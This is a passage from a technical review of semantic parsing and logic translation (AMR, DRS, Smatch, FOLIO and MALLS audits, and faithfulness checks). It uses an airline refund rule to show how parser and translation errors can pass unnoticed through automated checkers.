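AMR has no tense, no articles and no distinction between singular and plural. "I have deleted your file" and "I will delete your files" therefore get the same graph, although only the first means that the work is done. Checking whether an assistant did what it reported would require that difference.

AMR also doesn't represent the scope of quantifiers. It treats "every" as a modifier of its noun, so "Every student saw a teacher" has one graph for both of its readings. Minimal Recursion Semantics also gives this sentence a single structure, but its labels and constraints let a program derive a formula for each reading. AMR lacks these constraints, so a program that converts it to logic has to guess or use additional rules. AMR's minus sign for negation leaves scope unspecified too. "The airline did not contact a customer" can mean that it contacted nobody or that it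 missed one particular customer, and both meanings have the same graph.

Discourse Representation Structures (DRS) keep more of the logic. *Scope-enhanced Compositional Semantic Parsing for DRT* (2024) describes them as nested boxes, which act as quantifiers and can be joined by operators such as implication. Zhang, Meng and Bos (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Semantic Parsing*, use "Mary didn't commit a crime" as an example. Their compact notation lists its concepts in order, namely Mary, the time, the committing and the crime. The entry for the verb is

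```
commit.v.01 Agent -2 Time -1 Theme +1
```

The code after "commit" picks a sense from the dictionary WordNet, and the numbers point to other concepts, so "Agent -2" is the one two places back, Mary. A negation marker after Mary opens a new box, and everything after it is inside. As a formula, slightly simplified, the whole sentence is

```
∃x ( Mary(x) ∧ ¬∃t ∃e ∃y ( Before(t, now) ∧ Commit(e) ∧ Time(e, t)
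                           ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Theme(e, y) ∧ Crime(y) ) )
```

Mary is outside the negation and the crime is inside it, so the formula correctly denies that she committed any crime. It also places the denial in the past. A solver could use this formula, but such annotation is scarce. The English training set that Zhang and colleagues used has 9,560 examples, about a sixth as many as AMR's.

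### How a high score can hide a reversed meaning

Researchers usually score AMR parsers with Smatch, which compares the parser's graph with an annotator's. It breaks both graphs into small facts called triples. The airline graph has ten:

```
Concepts    c = contact-01   a = airline   p = customer
            k = cancel-01    t = ticket
Relations   ARG0(c, a)   ARG1(c, p)   ARG0(k, p)   ARG1(k, t)
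Negation    polarity(c, -)
```

The scoring program pairs up the nodes of the two graphs so that as many triples as possible match. If M triples match, the parser's graph has P triples and the annotator's has G, then

Smatch = 2M / (P + G)

which is 1 for identical graphs. Suppose the parser drops the negation and gets everything else right. It produces nine triples, all of which match, so the score is 18/19, or about 0.95. If the company's rule is that it must contact everyone who cancels, the sentence reports a breach, but this graph reports compliance. Now suppose the parser keeps the negation but swaps the airline and the customer, so that the customer failed to contact the airline. Eight of ten triples match, and the score is 0.80. The same mistakes cost even less in a longer sentence. With 30 triples, the scores would be 0.98 and 0.93.

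For comparison, *Better Smatch = Better Parser?* (Opitz and Frank, 2022) cites agreement between human annotators and a consensus graph of 0.83 for news and 0.79 for web text. A graph with its negation missing can easily score higher than that. Parsers also swap participants in real output. *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (Yuen, Chan and Mishra, 2026) shows an example in which a strong parser represented a teacher as leaving when it was a student who left.

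A graph's score can be misleadingly low or high. Opitz and Frank found two acceptable graphs for the phrase "Looking over to the flag" that scored only 0.2 because the annotator had picked an unusual sense of the verb. Another graph scored 0.88 even though the parser had reduced "imagine my amazement when I was awakened by an odd little voice" to amazement at the voice, leaving out the waking.

They also had 800 graphs from two strong parsers judged as wholes, allowing very minor deviations in meaning. On the standard AMR test data, 62% of each parser's graphs were acceptable. This probably understates how good the parsers were, because the sample came from sentences on which their graphs differed. The better parser's Smatch score was 0.77 on the sample, compared with 0.82–0.84 for such parsers on the full test set. Even so, a Smatch score above 0.8 clearly does not mean that 80% of sentences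 are parsed correctly.

The average is still harder to interpret because most papers pool triples over the whole test set, which gives more weight to sentences with more triples. "The bird sings" has three triples and "Jon Bon Jovi sings" has eight, most of which spell out the name, which is the easy part.

Song and Gildea (2019), in *SemBleu*, point out that Smatch can also fail to find the best pairing of nodes. Their alternative compares chains of connected nodes without pairing nodes first, so an error at a well-connected node lowers the score more. But it still measures overlap, and a missing negation affects only the few chains that should contain it.

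### A grammar and a trained parser on the same sentences

*A Comparative Analysis of Knowledge-Intensive and Data-Intensive Semantic Parsers* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2019) compares the two approaches on converting newspaper text into a graph form of the English Resource Grammar's meaning representations. The first parser, ACE, applies the grammar itself. The second is a neural parser that predicts the concepts for each word and then scores every possible link between them, without using grammar rules.

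The trained parser reached a Smatch score of 0.951, and ACE reached 0.937. ACE returned nothing for just over 1% of the sentences, which were counted as empty graphs. Without those sentences, it scored 0.946. The two parsers had similar overall scores but made different errors. The table gives the percentage that each parser got right.

| Construction | Example | Grammar | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
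| Names | Donald Trump | 83 | 91 |
| Verbs with a particle | set up two companies | 85 | 79 |
| Third argument of a basic verb | gave them to a new bureaucracy | 83 | 72 |
| "It" without a referent | it is suggested that … | 91 | 74 |
| Relative clause without "that" | the lead Brooklyn has held | 60 | 75 |
| Caused motion | laughed Bob off the stage | 41 | 55 |
| "Way" construction | dug his way out of prison | 7 | 4 |

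The trained parser did better than the grammar on names and on several constructions that the grammar covers poorly, but worse where a word's lexical entry specifies what must accompany it. Neither could handle the "way" construction, which does not occur in the parser's 35,314 training sentences.

For a rule about who did what to whom, the most relevant figure is how often a parser gets a predicate and all its arguments right. Here the order reverses, and the grammar leads the trained parser by 87.0% to 84.7%. The test set has about 4.8 predicates per sentence. If errors were independent, the grammar would get every predicate right in about 51% of sentences and the trained parser in about 45%, despite Smatch scores near 0.95. Errors probably cluster in certain sentences, so the true shares should be higher.

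The data favour the grammar because annotators built the collection by choosing among the grammar's own analyses, and about 11% of the original sentences are missing from it. On ordinary text, ACE would fail to return an analysis more often. The trained parser would still return graphs for those sentences, but this test doesn't measure how good they would be.

### Tests of single phenomena and new combinations

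Groschwitz, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *AMR Parsing is Far from Solved*, replaced the single score with 36 tests, called GrAPES. Most check only the relevant part of the graph, but those with deeply nested sentences require the whole graph to be right. In one example, a graph with a phrase attached to the wrong word would get a Smatch of 0.92 but zero on the attachment test. The strongest parser they tried, AMRBart, had an overall Smatch of 0.84. It is a fine-tuned version of the language model BART.

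| Test | Example | AMRBart, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Names seen in training | | 94 |
| Names not seen in training | Capitol Hill | 76 |
| Concepts not seen in training | gown | 45 |
| Commands | Go! | 66 |
| Attachment of a phrase | Sophie knew the journalist with the telescope | 66 |
| Omitted words | drive back and forth | 55 |
| Reference that depends on context | Obama's VP said the president forgot his coat | 39 |
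| Clauses within clauses | The lawyer said that you knew that the men mentioned … | 63 |
| The same with a relative clause | The girls who we claimed that you thought slept hated the lawyer | 17 |

AMRBart found the words needed for the attachment test in 95% of cases, so most of its errors there came from linking them wrongly, the same kind of mistake as attaching "within 24 hours" to the wrong verb. On an older measure of negation, AMRBart scored 73, compared with 84 overall.

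The last two rows test whether a parser can combine familiar parts in new ways. A person who understands "She thinks that they left" can also follow a sentence with three such clauses nested in it. AMRBart got all six of the simple sentences right but only 63% of the nested ones. Some of these go ten levels deep, and it did worse as the depth increased. Few policies nest clauses that deeply, but they often contain exceptions to exceptions.

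COGS is an artificial data set built for the same purpose. Its training sentences contain all the words and structures, and its test sentences combine them in new ways. SLOG extends it with harder structures. Groschwitz and colleagues note that a fine-tuned BART model got none of COGS's nested-clause sentences exactly right. They suggest that AMRBart did better on the nested clauses in GrAPES because AMR's training text is more varied. A parser that builds meaning step by step from the parts of a sentence had done very well on COGS, but it got 58% of those GrAPES clauses right, slightly fewer than AMRBart. Groschwitz and colleagues used a version tuned for ordinary AMR text, which may explain part of the difference.

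### Unfamiliar words and subjects

The ranking of parsers can change with the type of text. The two parsers in Opitz and Frank's study tied on the standard data, but on the novel *The Little Prince* one produced acceptable graphs for 69% of the sampled sentences and the other for 58%. Their Smatch scores on the novel were almost identical, so anyone choosing a parser by those scores would have missed the difference. Yuen and colleagues say accuracy may also drop on biomedical text.

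Unfamiliar senses of words are particularly risky, because a trained parser tends to fall back on a sense from its training data. In "She saw a harrier, a golden eagle, and a hobby", the hobby is a small falcon, not a pastime. Zhang and colleagues tested parsers on 500 sentences, each with at least one concept that was absent from training and was not the word's first dictionary sense. They then used a program to look up every word in WordNet and put the definitions before the sentence. This nearly doubled the performance of earlier parsers on the unfamiliar concepts, but raised the best model's Smatch on ordinary sentences only from 0.907 to 0.914. A company could probably add definitions of its own terms this way.

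### Results from 2025 and 2026

General-purpose language models have not replaced specialized parsers for AMR. Li and Fowlie gave GPT-4o five example graphs and asked it to parse a sentence. It scored 0.60, while the best specialized parser scored 0.846. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the score to 0.55. Fine-tuned language models come much closer. In the comparison by Yuen and colleagues, a Llama model scored 0.80 and Flan-T5 scored 0.83, while the specialized parser AMRBart scored 0.842.

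GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is probably a poor guide to what current models could do. Its low score also came largely from AMR's conventions. It got only 4% of commands right, compared with AMRBart's 66%, and 14% of the words that AMR splits into several nodes, such as "teacher", which becomes a person who teaches. It did better than AMRBart on concepts missing from the AMR training data, with 61% against 45%. A model can understand a sentence and still fail to write the correct graph that a solver needs.

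Yuen and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to correct AMRBart's graphs. Their system turns each graph back into a sentence, has GPT-4o compare that sentence with the original, and edits the graph where the two differ in meaning. It changed about 31% of the graphs for the difficult GrAPES sentences and raised their Smatch score from 0.800 to 0.822. On the standard data, it changed 6% of the graphs and the score hardly moved. A manual evaluation of one run found an accuracy of 91%. GPT-5.2 and o3, though more capable, did no better because they tended to make unnecessary changes.

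DRS parsing scores on ordinary sentences now look excellent. Zhang and Bos (2025), in *Is neural semantic parsing good at ellipsis resolution, or isn't it?*, report 0.963 for a fine-tuned Gemma2-9B. The same model scored 0.907 in the 2024 study, but most of the difference may come from the newer paper's use of another Smatch implementation. On 120 texts with a shortened verb phrase, as in "Ann hoped to succeed, but she didn't", Gemma2-9B's score fell to 0.781. Adding 600 machine-made training examples raised it to 0.892, and the best model reached 0.906.

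Unexpectedly, the best model failed to fill in the missing verb phrase in only three of the 120 cases. It more often chose or attached the wrong relation between the clauses, and 16% of its errors were in the order of tense and negation. More than half of the texts contained a negation. Sentences of this kind are common in customer service ("Flexible fares are refundable, but yours isn't"), and a mistake about the negation would change the verdict.

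### Silent errors, refusals and combinations

A malformed graph is the closest equivalent in a trained parser to a grammar's failure to parse a sentence, and malformed graphs become more common when sentences are hard. For Gemma2-9B, the rate rose from 4.6% on ordinary sentences to 17.3% on those with ellipsis. A checker should therefore treat a malformed graph as an abstention rather than repair it. Li and Fowlie used a script that fixes brackets and merges stray pieces, which raised the share of usable GPT-4o graphs from 86% to 98%. That makes sense in a study of parsing, but in a checker it would hide parsing failures.

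Some parsers never produce malformed output, because they assemble the graph by fixed rules and use a neural network only to choose among the steps. One of these, AMS-Parser, scored 0.871 with no malformed graphs in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Other programs can use its output more easily, but users can't detect its errors by looking for malformed graphs.

Token probabilities could give a better warning. The parser already computes them, so a program could keep the neural graph when they are high and turn to the grammar, or to a person, when they are low. Multiplying them across the whole graph gives a crude measure, because 40 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each come to only 0.67. Checking the tokens that the verdict depends on would be more useful. If the parser gave ":polarity -" a probability near 0.5, the checker should abstain, however certain the rest of the graph is.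 This method fails when the parser gives a wrong token a high probability, as it may well do with the hobby.

Another approach is to train a second model to judge the first one's output. *Automatic Accuracy Prediction for AMR Parsing* (2019) estimates a graph's Smatch score from the sentence and the graph, without an annotator's graph for comparison. It also estimates scores for separate aspects of the graph, which a checker would need more than the total. Even if the total were predicted perfectly, the airline graph without its negation would still score about 0.95.

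Cao and colleagues suggest combining the outputs of a grammar and a trained parser in future work. In their results, the grammar gets 13.0% of predicates wrong and the trained parser 15.3%. As a rough estimate, both would be wrong on about 2% of predicates if their errors were independent, and on about 5% if the errors had a correlation of 0.25, the figure that Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models. The correlation may be lower here because the two parsers tend to fail on different constructions, although the trained parser learned from the grammar's analyses. A checker that accepted only matching analyses would remove most of the silent errors. If the errors were independent, though, the parsers would disagree on about a quarter of all predicates, and someone would have to resolve at least one disagreement in roughly three out of four sentences.

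## Language models as translators into logic

GPT-4o did poorly at AMR largely because AMR has special conventions. Logical formulas and solver code are far more common than AMR in textbooks and public software, which probably helps language models write them. Most researchers now skip the linguistic graph and ask a model to write the formula directly.

### Translate, parse, repair

Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, established the method. Mensfelt and colleagues describe an example from Logic-LM. The text states that all squares have four sides and that all four-sided things are shapes, and the question is whether all squares are shapes. The model lists the predicates it will use, explains each one briefly, and turns the two premises and the conclusion into formulas. The first premise becomes

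```
∀x ( Square(x) → FourSided(x) )
```

Prover9 then confirms that the conclusion follows. It is a program that searches for proofs in first-order logic, the logic of predicates and quantifiers used in the refund example.

Before the formulas reach the prover, a parser checks their syntax. If it finds an error, the system pastes the error message into a new prompt and asks the model for a corrected version. This repeats until the formulas pass or the system reaches a fixed number of attempts. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) describes many refinements. Some developers fine-tune the model on pairs of sentences and formulas. Others add similar solved examples to the prompt, or split a long sentence into simpler parts. Developers can also prevent syntax errors by restricting the model at every step to tokens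 that can continue a well-formed formula.

Results also depend on the target language. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) compared four and found that first-order logic worked best. Models did worst with Pyke, a rule language, where they often left out necessary line breaks. A very small language can be even easier to translate into. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (Ramírez and Alvarez, 2026) used a handful of predicates, such as before(x, y) and position(x, n), for ordering puzzles. On 120 generated puzzles, Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for a home computer, reached 98.3% accuracy with a single translation, compared with 70.0% for a majority vote over five of its direct answers. But another small model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, often failed to write usable constraints once the language included statements about whole groups, such as "every data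 task comes before every model task".

### One sentence, six translations

Suppose an airline's rule is "Every passenger who cancels within 24 hours and has not checked in gets a refund", and Early(x) stands for cancelling within 24 hours. Here are a faithful formula and five faulty ones:

```
Faithful              ∀x ( Passenger(x) ∧ Early(x) ∧ ¬CheckedIn(x) → Refund(x) )
Missing bracket       ∀x ( Passenger(x) ∧ Early(x) ∧ ¬CheckedIn(x) → Refund(x)
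Extra argument        ∀x ( Passenger(x) ∧ Early(x) ∧ ¬CheckedIn(x) → Refund(x, airline) )
Reversed implication  ∀x ( Refund(x) → Passenger(x) ∧ Early(x) ∧ ¬CheckedIn(x) )
Wrong quantifier      ∃x ( Passenger(x) ∧ Early(x) ∧ ¬CheckedIn(x) ∧ Refund(x) )
Dropped condition     ∀x ( Passenger(x) ∧ Early(x) → Refund(x) )
```

Omar and Dana both cancel after ten hours, but only Dana has checked in. A chatbot promises each of them a refund, and the checker tests both promises.

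| Formula | Parser | Promise to Omar | Promise to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | accepts | pass | abstain |
| Missing bracket | rejects | | |
| Extra argument | rejects | | |
| Reversed implication | accepts | abstain | fail |
| Wrong quantifier | accepts | abstain | abstain |
| Dropped condition | accepts | pass | pass |

The parser rejects the missing bracket as a syntax error. It rejects the extra argument because the chatbot's claim uses Refund with one argument, and a predicate must take the same number of arguments each time it is used. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) lists these two faults and unbound variables as the errors such a check typically catches.

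The last three formulas are valid logic, so the parser accepts them and the repair loop stops. The reversed implication means that only such passengers get refunds, and the wrong quantifier means that at least one of them gets a refund. The formula with the dropped condition gives the right verdict for Omar, but it also counts the promise to Dana as correct, which the rule does not support. A solver can sometimes expose errors by reporting that several formulas contradict one another, but each of these three is consistent on its own.

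Repairing translations that fail to run can reduce accuracy. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, found that 341 of 2,040 translations from one small model, or about 17%, would not run in Prover9. Common causes were malformed formulas and predicates with inconsistent numbers of arguments. In a preliminary test, they sent the error messages back to the model up to three times. More formulas ran, but accuracy fell because the repaired versions had more errors of meaning. They note that Logic-LM showed the same pattern. As with malformed AMR graphs, it may be safer for a checker to abstain than to repair.

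### How often the formula is right

Early results varied widely between datasets. On FOLIO, a set of short stories with formulas written by experts, GPT-4 scored about 52% without examples in the prompt and 62% with them. On MALLS, a set of 28,000 sentences and formulas that GPT-4 itself generated, it scored around 80%.

Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, attribute much of this disagreement to the scoring. Each FOLIO story comes with a conclusion labelled true, false or unknown, and a translation counts as correct if the formulas lead to the right label. A story with one bad formula can therefore score the same as a story in which every formula is bad. The MALLS score compares truth tables and ignores quantifiers, so a formula that differs from the reference only in having "some" instead of "every" can still get full marks. But a correct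 translation of "Every country located in EU is an EU country" gets only 7/8 if it uses one predicate for "country in the EU" where the reference uses two.

In their own test, the model gets a list of predicates with explanations and writes a formula for each sentence. A solver then checks whether the formula is logically equivalent to the reference. The test used 159 logic textbook exercises about scenes made of geometric blocks, and 1,565 sentences from FOLIO. The table gives the percentage of formulas that were equivalent.

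| Model | Textbook | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94 | 80 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85 | 74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 | 72 |

These prompts contained no solved examples, so better prompts might raise the scores. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better.

A model could do well here by remembering published answers. To test for this, Brunello and colleagues generated new variants of each formula by changing one connective, quantifier or negation, and asked the models to pick the original from among up to eight variants. o3-mini was right on every textbook exercise and on 95% of the FOLIO sentences, so memory is unlikely to explain its results. In a harder test, the models had to rank the correct formula and an equivalent one at the top, and two forms of its negation at the bottom. o3-mini did this for 89% of the textbook exercises. GPT-4o-mini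 did it for only 32%, although it had translated 84% correctly, so a model can evidently write a correct formula without being able to recognize the same meaning in another form.

Some of the remaining errors were in the data. The researchers inspected 302 FOLIO sentences on which both OpenAI models had failed in every run, and found that 93 had a wrong reference formula. For "Some musicians love music", the dataset has

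```
∃x ( Musician(x) → Love(x, music) )
```

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so this formula is true if the world contains anything that is not a musician, such as a chair. o3-mini correctly wrote ∧ instead of →, but the test marked its answer wrong. If o3-mini was also right on the other 92, its FOLIO score would rise from 80% to about 86%.

### Wrong reference answers

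In a later, larger inspection, *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers checked all 275 items in FOLIO's validation set and 100 from the supposedly human-verified part of MALLS. They found that the reference formula was wrong for 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items. For example, one MALLS sentence is "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities", but its formula means the reverse, that every relaxing vacation includes both.

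The FOLIO figure overstates the share of faulty sentences, because 73 of the items are whole stories of about six sentences, and one bad sentence makes the whole story wrong. If every faulty item had only one bad sentence, about 18% of the sentences would be wrong. The MALLS items are single sentences. Some of their errors probably come from the instructions to the original annotators, which allowed either quantifier when a sentence had no explicit "every" or "some". For example, the instructions accepted a formula meaning "some turtle has a shell and can swim" for a sentence about turtles in general.

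A correct formula is never equivalent to an incorrect one, so a perfect translator would score at most 57.5% against the original FOLIO references. Wrong references also make it hard to tell good models from mediocre ones. An earlier version of the paper, which counted slightly fewer errors, gives these FOLIO scores:

| Model | Original references, % | Corrected references, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 72.7 |
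| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5 | 58.5 |

Gemma's lead over GPT-4o-mini grows from 2.5 to 11.6 points. In the revised paper, corrected references raise scores by 11 to 23 points across the two datasets.

### More than one right answer

Even a correct reference can be unfair if the sentence has another legitimate reading. The reviewers called a sentence ambiguous if at least two non-equivalent formulas were defensible with the predicates fixed. The paper's first version classed 48% of the MALLS sentences as ambiguous, and the revision classed 51%. The figure for FOLIO is 17.8%.

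Many of the ambiguities are ordinary. "Some pets are not mammals" may mean at least one pet or at least two. "Either monkeys or birds" may or may not allow both. "A child has a mother" is presumably about all children, but a sentence of the same form could describe a particular child. A stricter definition of ambiguity would give a lower figure, and the researchers acknowledge that other criteria are possible.

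Suppose that 51% of sentences have two readings, and that a perfect translator happens to pick the reference's reading half the time. It would score

0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 ≈ 0.75

without making a mistake. A fairer test would accept any of the legitimate formulas.

The word "if" causes a more serious ambiguity for a checker. "An organization is non-profit if it has a charitable mission …" may give one way of qualifying, or it may define the term, in which case nothing else qualifies. The refund rule at the start of this reference avoids this ambiguity by using "if and only if". With a plain "if", the rule would specify when a refund is due but not when it isn't. It would then neither support nor contradict the promise to the customer who cancelled a basic fare after 30 hours, and the verdict would change from fail to abstain.

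Careful writing reduces errors and ambiguity. The reviewers also looked at 213 textbook exercises like those in the earlier test, and found no wrong formulas and ambiguity in only 8.4% of the sentences. A company could probably get closer to that figure by rewriting its rules before anyone translates them.

### Choosing the predicates

In the tests that compare formulas, the model received its predicates in advance. Without them, it must also choose its own. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues give the example "Every student passed some exam". One formula might use Passed(x, y) for a student and an exam, while another uses the single predicate PassedSomeExam(x). Both are correct, but the second can't express which exam a student passed. A third might include grades. Brunello and colleagues found no work that directly measures how well models make such choices.

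Choosing predicates is especially difficult when a text uses different words for the same thing. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025) reworded logic problems to include such variation, and accuracy under direct prompting fell from 51% to 24%. The models tended to give different symbols to expressions with the same meaning. If "refund" and "your money back" become separate predicates, for example, the solver can neither confirm nor refute a promise of "your money back" using a refund policy. Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably fix this.

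Bansal and colleagues saw a similar error when a model's translation used both Dog and CuteDog without a rule that cute dogs are dogs. Prover9 then returned "uncertain" for questions that had a definite answer. As long as the checker passes only claims it can prove, errors like these mostly make it abstain needlessly. A fixed list of predicates would prevent many of them, though the model would still have to match each phrase to the right predicate.

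### When the words change but the logic doesn't

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether translation into logic makes reasoning less dependent on familiar content. They used 81 FOLIO problems and altered versions with the same logic but implausible nouns. Five open models attempted both versions, either by reasoning step by step in ordinary language or by using LINC, which translates each problem ten times and takes a majority vote over Prover9's answers. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original problems, then on the altered ones.

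| Model | Step by step | LINC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 87.7 → 61.7 | 60.5 → 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 → 72.8 | 60.5 → 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7 → 86.4 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6 → 90.1 | 69.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9 → 90.1 | 70.4 → 74.1 |

LINC was steadier, but it was less accurate in every case. With the three better models, it was only slightly steadier. On the full FOLIO validation set, LINC again did worse than step-by-step reasoning with all five models. Asking the model to explain each translation before writing the formula helped, but LINC still did worse. These models are small and no longer current, so the results are weak evidence about the accuracy of the best models today.

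Recent tests in mathematics show that stronger models are sensitive to wording too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) had models translate theorems and their proofs into the language of the Lean proof assistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro got between 17.2% and 22.5% fully correct on one benchmark, depending on the style of the original text. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) found that rewording mostly leads to code that doesn't compile, which a checker can detect, and less often to valid translations that disagree in meaning. This may not hold for one-line rules, which are much simpler than Lean code and so have fewer ways to fail visibly.

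### Training a model to work with a solver

A solver can also help to train the translator. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to write SMT-LIB programs, run them in the solver Z3, revise them in response to the results, and then give an answer. A teacher model first attempted each training problem several times. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the attempts that reached the right answer and included a nontrivial program that ran and used the content of the problem. They then trained the smaller models to prefer good attempts over bad ones, including right answers with weak formal support among the bad.

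The test covered 37 benchmarks and 7,254 problems, with four attempts at each problem. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model | Accuracy per attempt, % | All four attempts correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 85.6 → 97.0 | 64.1 → 91.7 |
| 9B | 94.8 → 97.7 | 85.8 → 93.4 |
| 27B | 99.1 → 99.5 | 97.7 → 98.6 |

The all-four measure matters for a checker, which should give the same verdict each time it runs. If the 4B model's errors had been independent before training, all four attempts would have been right for 0.856⁴ ≈ 54% of problems. The actual figure was 64%, so its errors clustered on certain problems. Most of the improvement came from problems that it had previously solved on only some attempts. Of 2,379 such problems, it solved 86.7% on all four attempts after training. It also needed 2.5 solver calls per attempt, down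 from 4.1.

The larger models gained much less. The 27B model was already right 99.1% of the time, which left little room to measure improvement. The training is therefore most useful for making small models more reliable.

### Right answers from wrong formulas

These scores count final answers, and a right answer can come from a wrong formula. Suppose that a model reverses every implication in the example about squares:

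```
Premises     ∀x ( FourSided(x) → Square(x) )
             ∀x ( Shape(x) → FourSided(x) )
Conclusion   ∀x ( Shape(x) → Square(x) )
```

The premises are now that everything with four sides is a square and that every shape has four sides. It follows that every shape is a square, so Prover9 returns "true", which is the right answer to the original question even though all three formulas are wrong. A wrong formula can also go unnoticed because the proof doesn't use it. If the right answer is "unknown", a translation that loses a vital connection may produce that answer by accident.

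FOLIO's developers used a theorem prover to check that the dataset's formulas led to the right labels. The first version of *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* reports that the original formulas gave the dataset's label for 82% of the conclusions, even though reviewers found errors in 39% of all items. Some of the labels were also wrong.

Sequent-Prover's answers are even weaker evidence about its formulas, because the model writes the final answer itself after seeing the solver's results. It could probably answer some of the benchmarks' general-knowledge and medical questions from memory. Ganguly and colleagues recognize that a solver may correctly solve the wrong problem, so they also measure the quality of the programs, including how much of the problem appears in the program. That should expose a missing condition, but a program with a reversed implication could still score well because it contains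 all the right predicates.

A translation error that still gives the right answer does no harm to someone who has only one question. But if the error is in the translation of a company's rule, it can leave the verdict for Omar unchanged and still produce the wrong one for Dana.

### From missing analyses to silent errors

Language models have largely removed the coverage problem of hand-written grammars. They don't need a lexical entry for every use of "exercise", and they can produce a formula for almost any sentence. Small models still often produce malformed output, but developers can prevent syntax errors by restricting what the model may write.

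Accuracy has improved as well. o3-mini gave one formula for each textbook exercise, and 94% of these formulas were correct. The English Resource Grammar's 94%, by contrast, probably counts a sentence as correct if any of the grammar's analyses is correct. The texts are very different, and o3-mini received its predicates in advance, but a single correct formula is much closer to what a solver needs. Accuracy is lower on ordinary sentences. In the first version of the audit, Gemma 4 31B correctly translated 84.6% of the unambiguous MALLS sentences.

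Most of the remaining errors produce no warning, as with trained parsers, because a wrong formula usually looks as valid as a right one.

Keeping predicates consistent across a long document also remains difficult. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues found almost no complete systems that reliably formalize whole collections of written specifications. A company would need such a system for its rulebook.

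## Testing whether a translation is faithful

A solver works with whatever formula it receives, so a checker needs some other way to tell whether the formula matches the sentence. Clark and Katz state the task exactly. Let N be a sentence and M(N) the set of its admissible readings, each written as a formula. A language model proposes a formula φ. The test has to decide whether

```
there is a reading I in M(N) such that φ ≡ I
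```

where ≡ means that two formulas agree in every possible situation. Matching one reading is enough. A formula for either reading of "Every student saw a teacher" is faithful, but a formula meaning that every student saw every teacher is not.

A solver can usually check whether φ and I are equivalent. It is given ¬(φ ↔ I), which is true when φ and I differ in truth value, and if it returns "unsat", they are equivalent. Finding M(N) is harder, because a new sentence doesn't come with a list of its readings. Every method has to use a substitute for that list, such as a language model's judgment, a second translation, a few examples or the output of a grammar.

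A test can reject a good formula or accept a bad one, so it needs a separate score for each kind of error. On one of Clark and Katz's benchmarks, 76.9% of the translations were wrong, so a test that rejected everything would have been 76.9% accurate. A test's usefulness also depends on how accurate the translator is. Suppose that 90% of translations are right, and that a test accepts 95% of the right ones and rejects half of the wrong ones. The test then accepts right translations for 85.5% of all sentences and wrong translations for 5%, so about 5.5% of the translations it accepts are wrong.

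### Asking a language model to judge

The simplest test is to show a model the sentence and the formula and ask whether they match. Clark and Katz tried this with three small open models, using correct formulas and altered versions of them. Each altered version had a single change, such as a reversed implication, a dropped condition or swapped predicate arguments. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas accepted, then the percentage of altered ones rejected. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA are collections of artificial reasoning problems in simple English. LongFaithCheck is Clark and Katz's own benchmark, with 7 to 10 predicates in each formula.

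| Judge | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80 / 98 | 95 / 98 | 99 / 50 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100 / 54 | 99 / 42 | 99 / 29 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 / 42 | 83 / 61 | 100 / 5 |
| Majority of the three | 99 / 61 | 97 / 65 | 100 / 27 |

The judges approve nearly all of the longer formulas. The majority vote rejects fewer altered formulas than Qwen does alone, because the other two models tend to approve the same bad ones.

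Stronger judges also miss errors. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge formalizations and checked 50 of its decisions by hand. The judge had missed six subtle errors and flagged some formulas that were logically equivalent to the right one. In one problem, it missed that the translating model had translated "a design by Max" with a predicate meaning that Max adores the design.

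### Translating back into English

Another approach turns the formula back into English and compares the result with the original sentence. *VeriTrans* (Liu, Kodakandla and colleagues, 2026) compares the words, using a score that gives more weight to rare words and ignores word order. Ignoring word order is a serious weakness for logic. The rule in the previous section was "Every passenger who cancels within 24 hours and has not checked in gets a refund". If the formula reverses the implication, it comes back as "Every passenger who gets a refund cancels within 24 hours and has not checked in", which gets a perfect score because it has the same fifteen words. Losing the word "not" would still give a score of about 97% if all words had equal weight.

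Liu, Kodakandla and colleagues tested the score on 2,100 items, which GPT-4o-mini translated into propositional logic, a logic without quantifiers. Of the formulas that scored 90 or more, 98.3% were equivalent to the reference, compared with 54.1% of those below 70. But keeping only the items that scored at least 75 (68% of the total) did not make the solver's final answers more accurate. They were 94.2% correct, compared with 94.5% for all items. This is hard to explain, because their other figures imply that the filter should have raised the share of equivalent formulas from about 84% to about 96%, and an equivalent formula always gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues say that the check does not test semantic equivalence.

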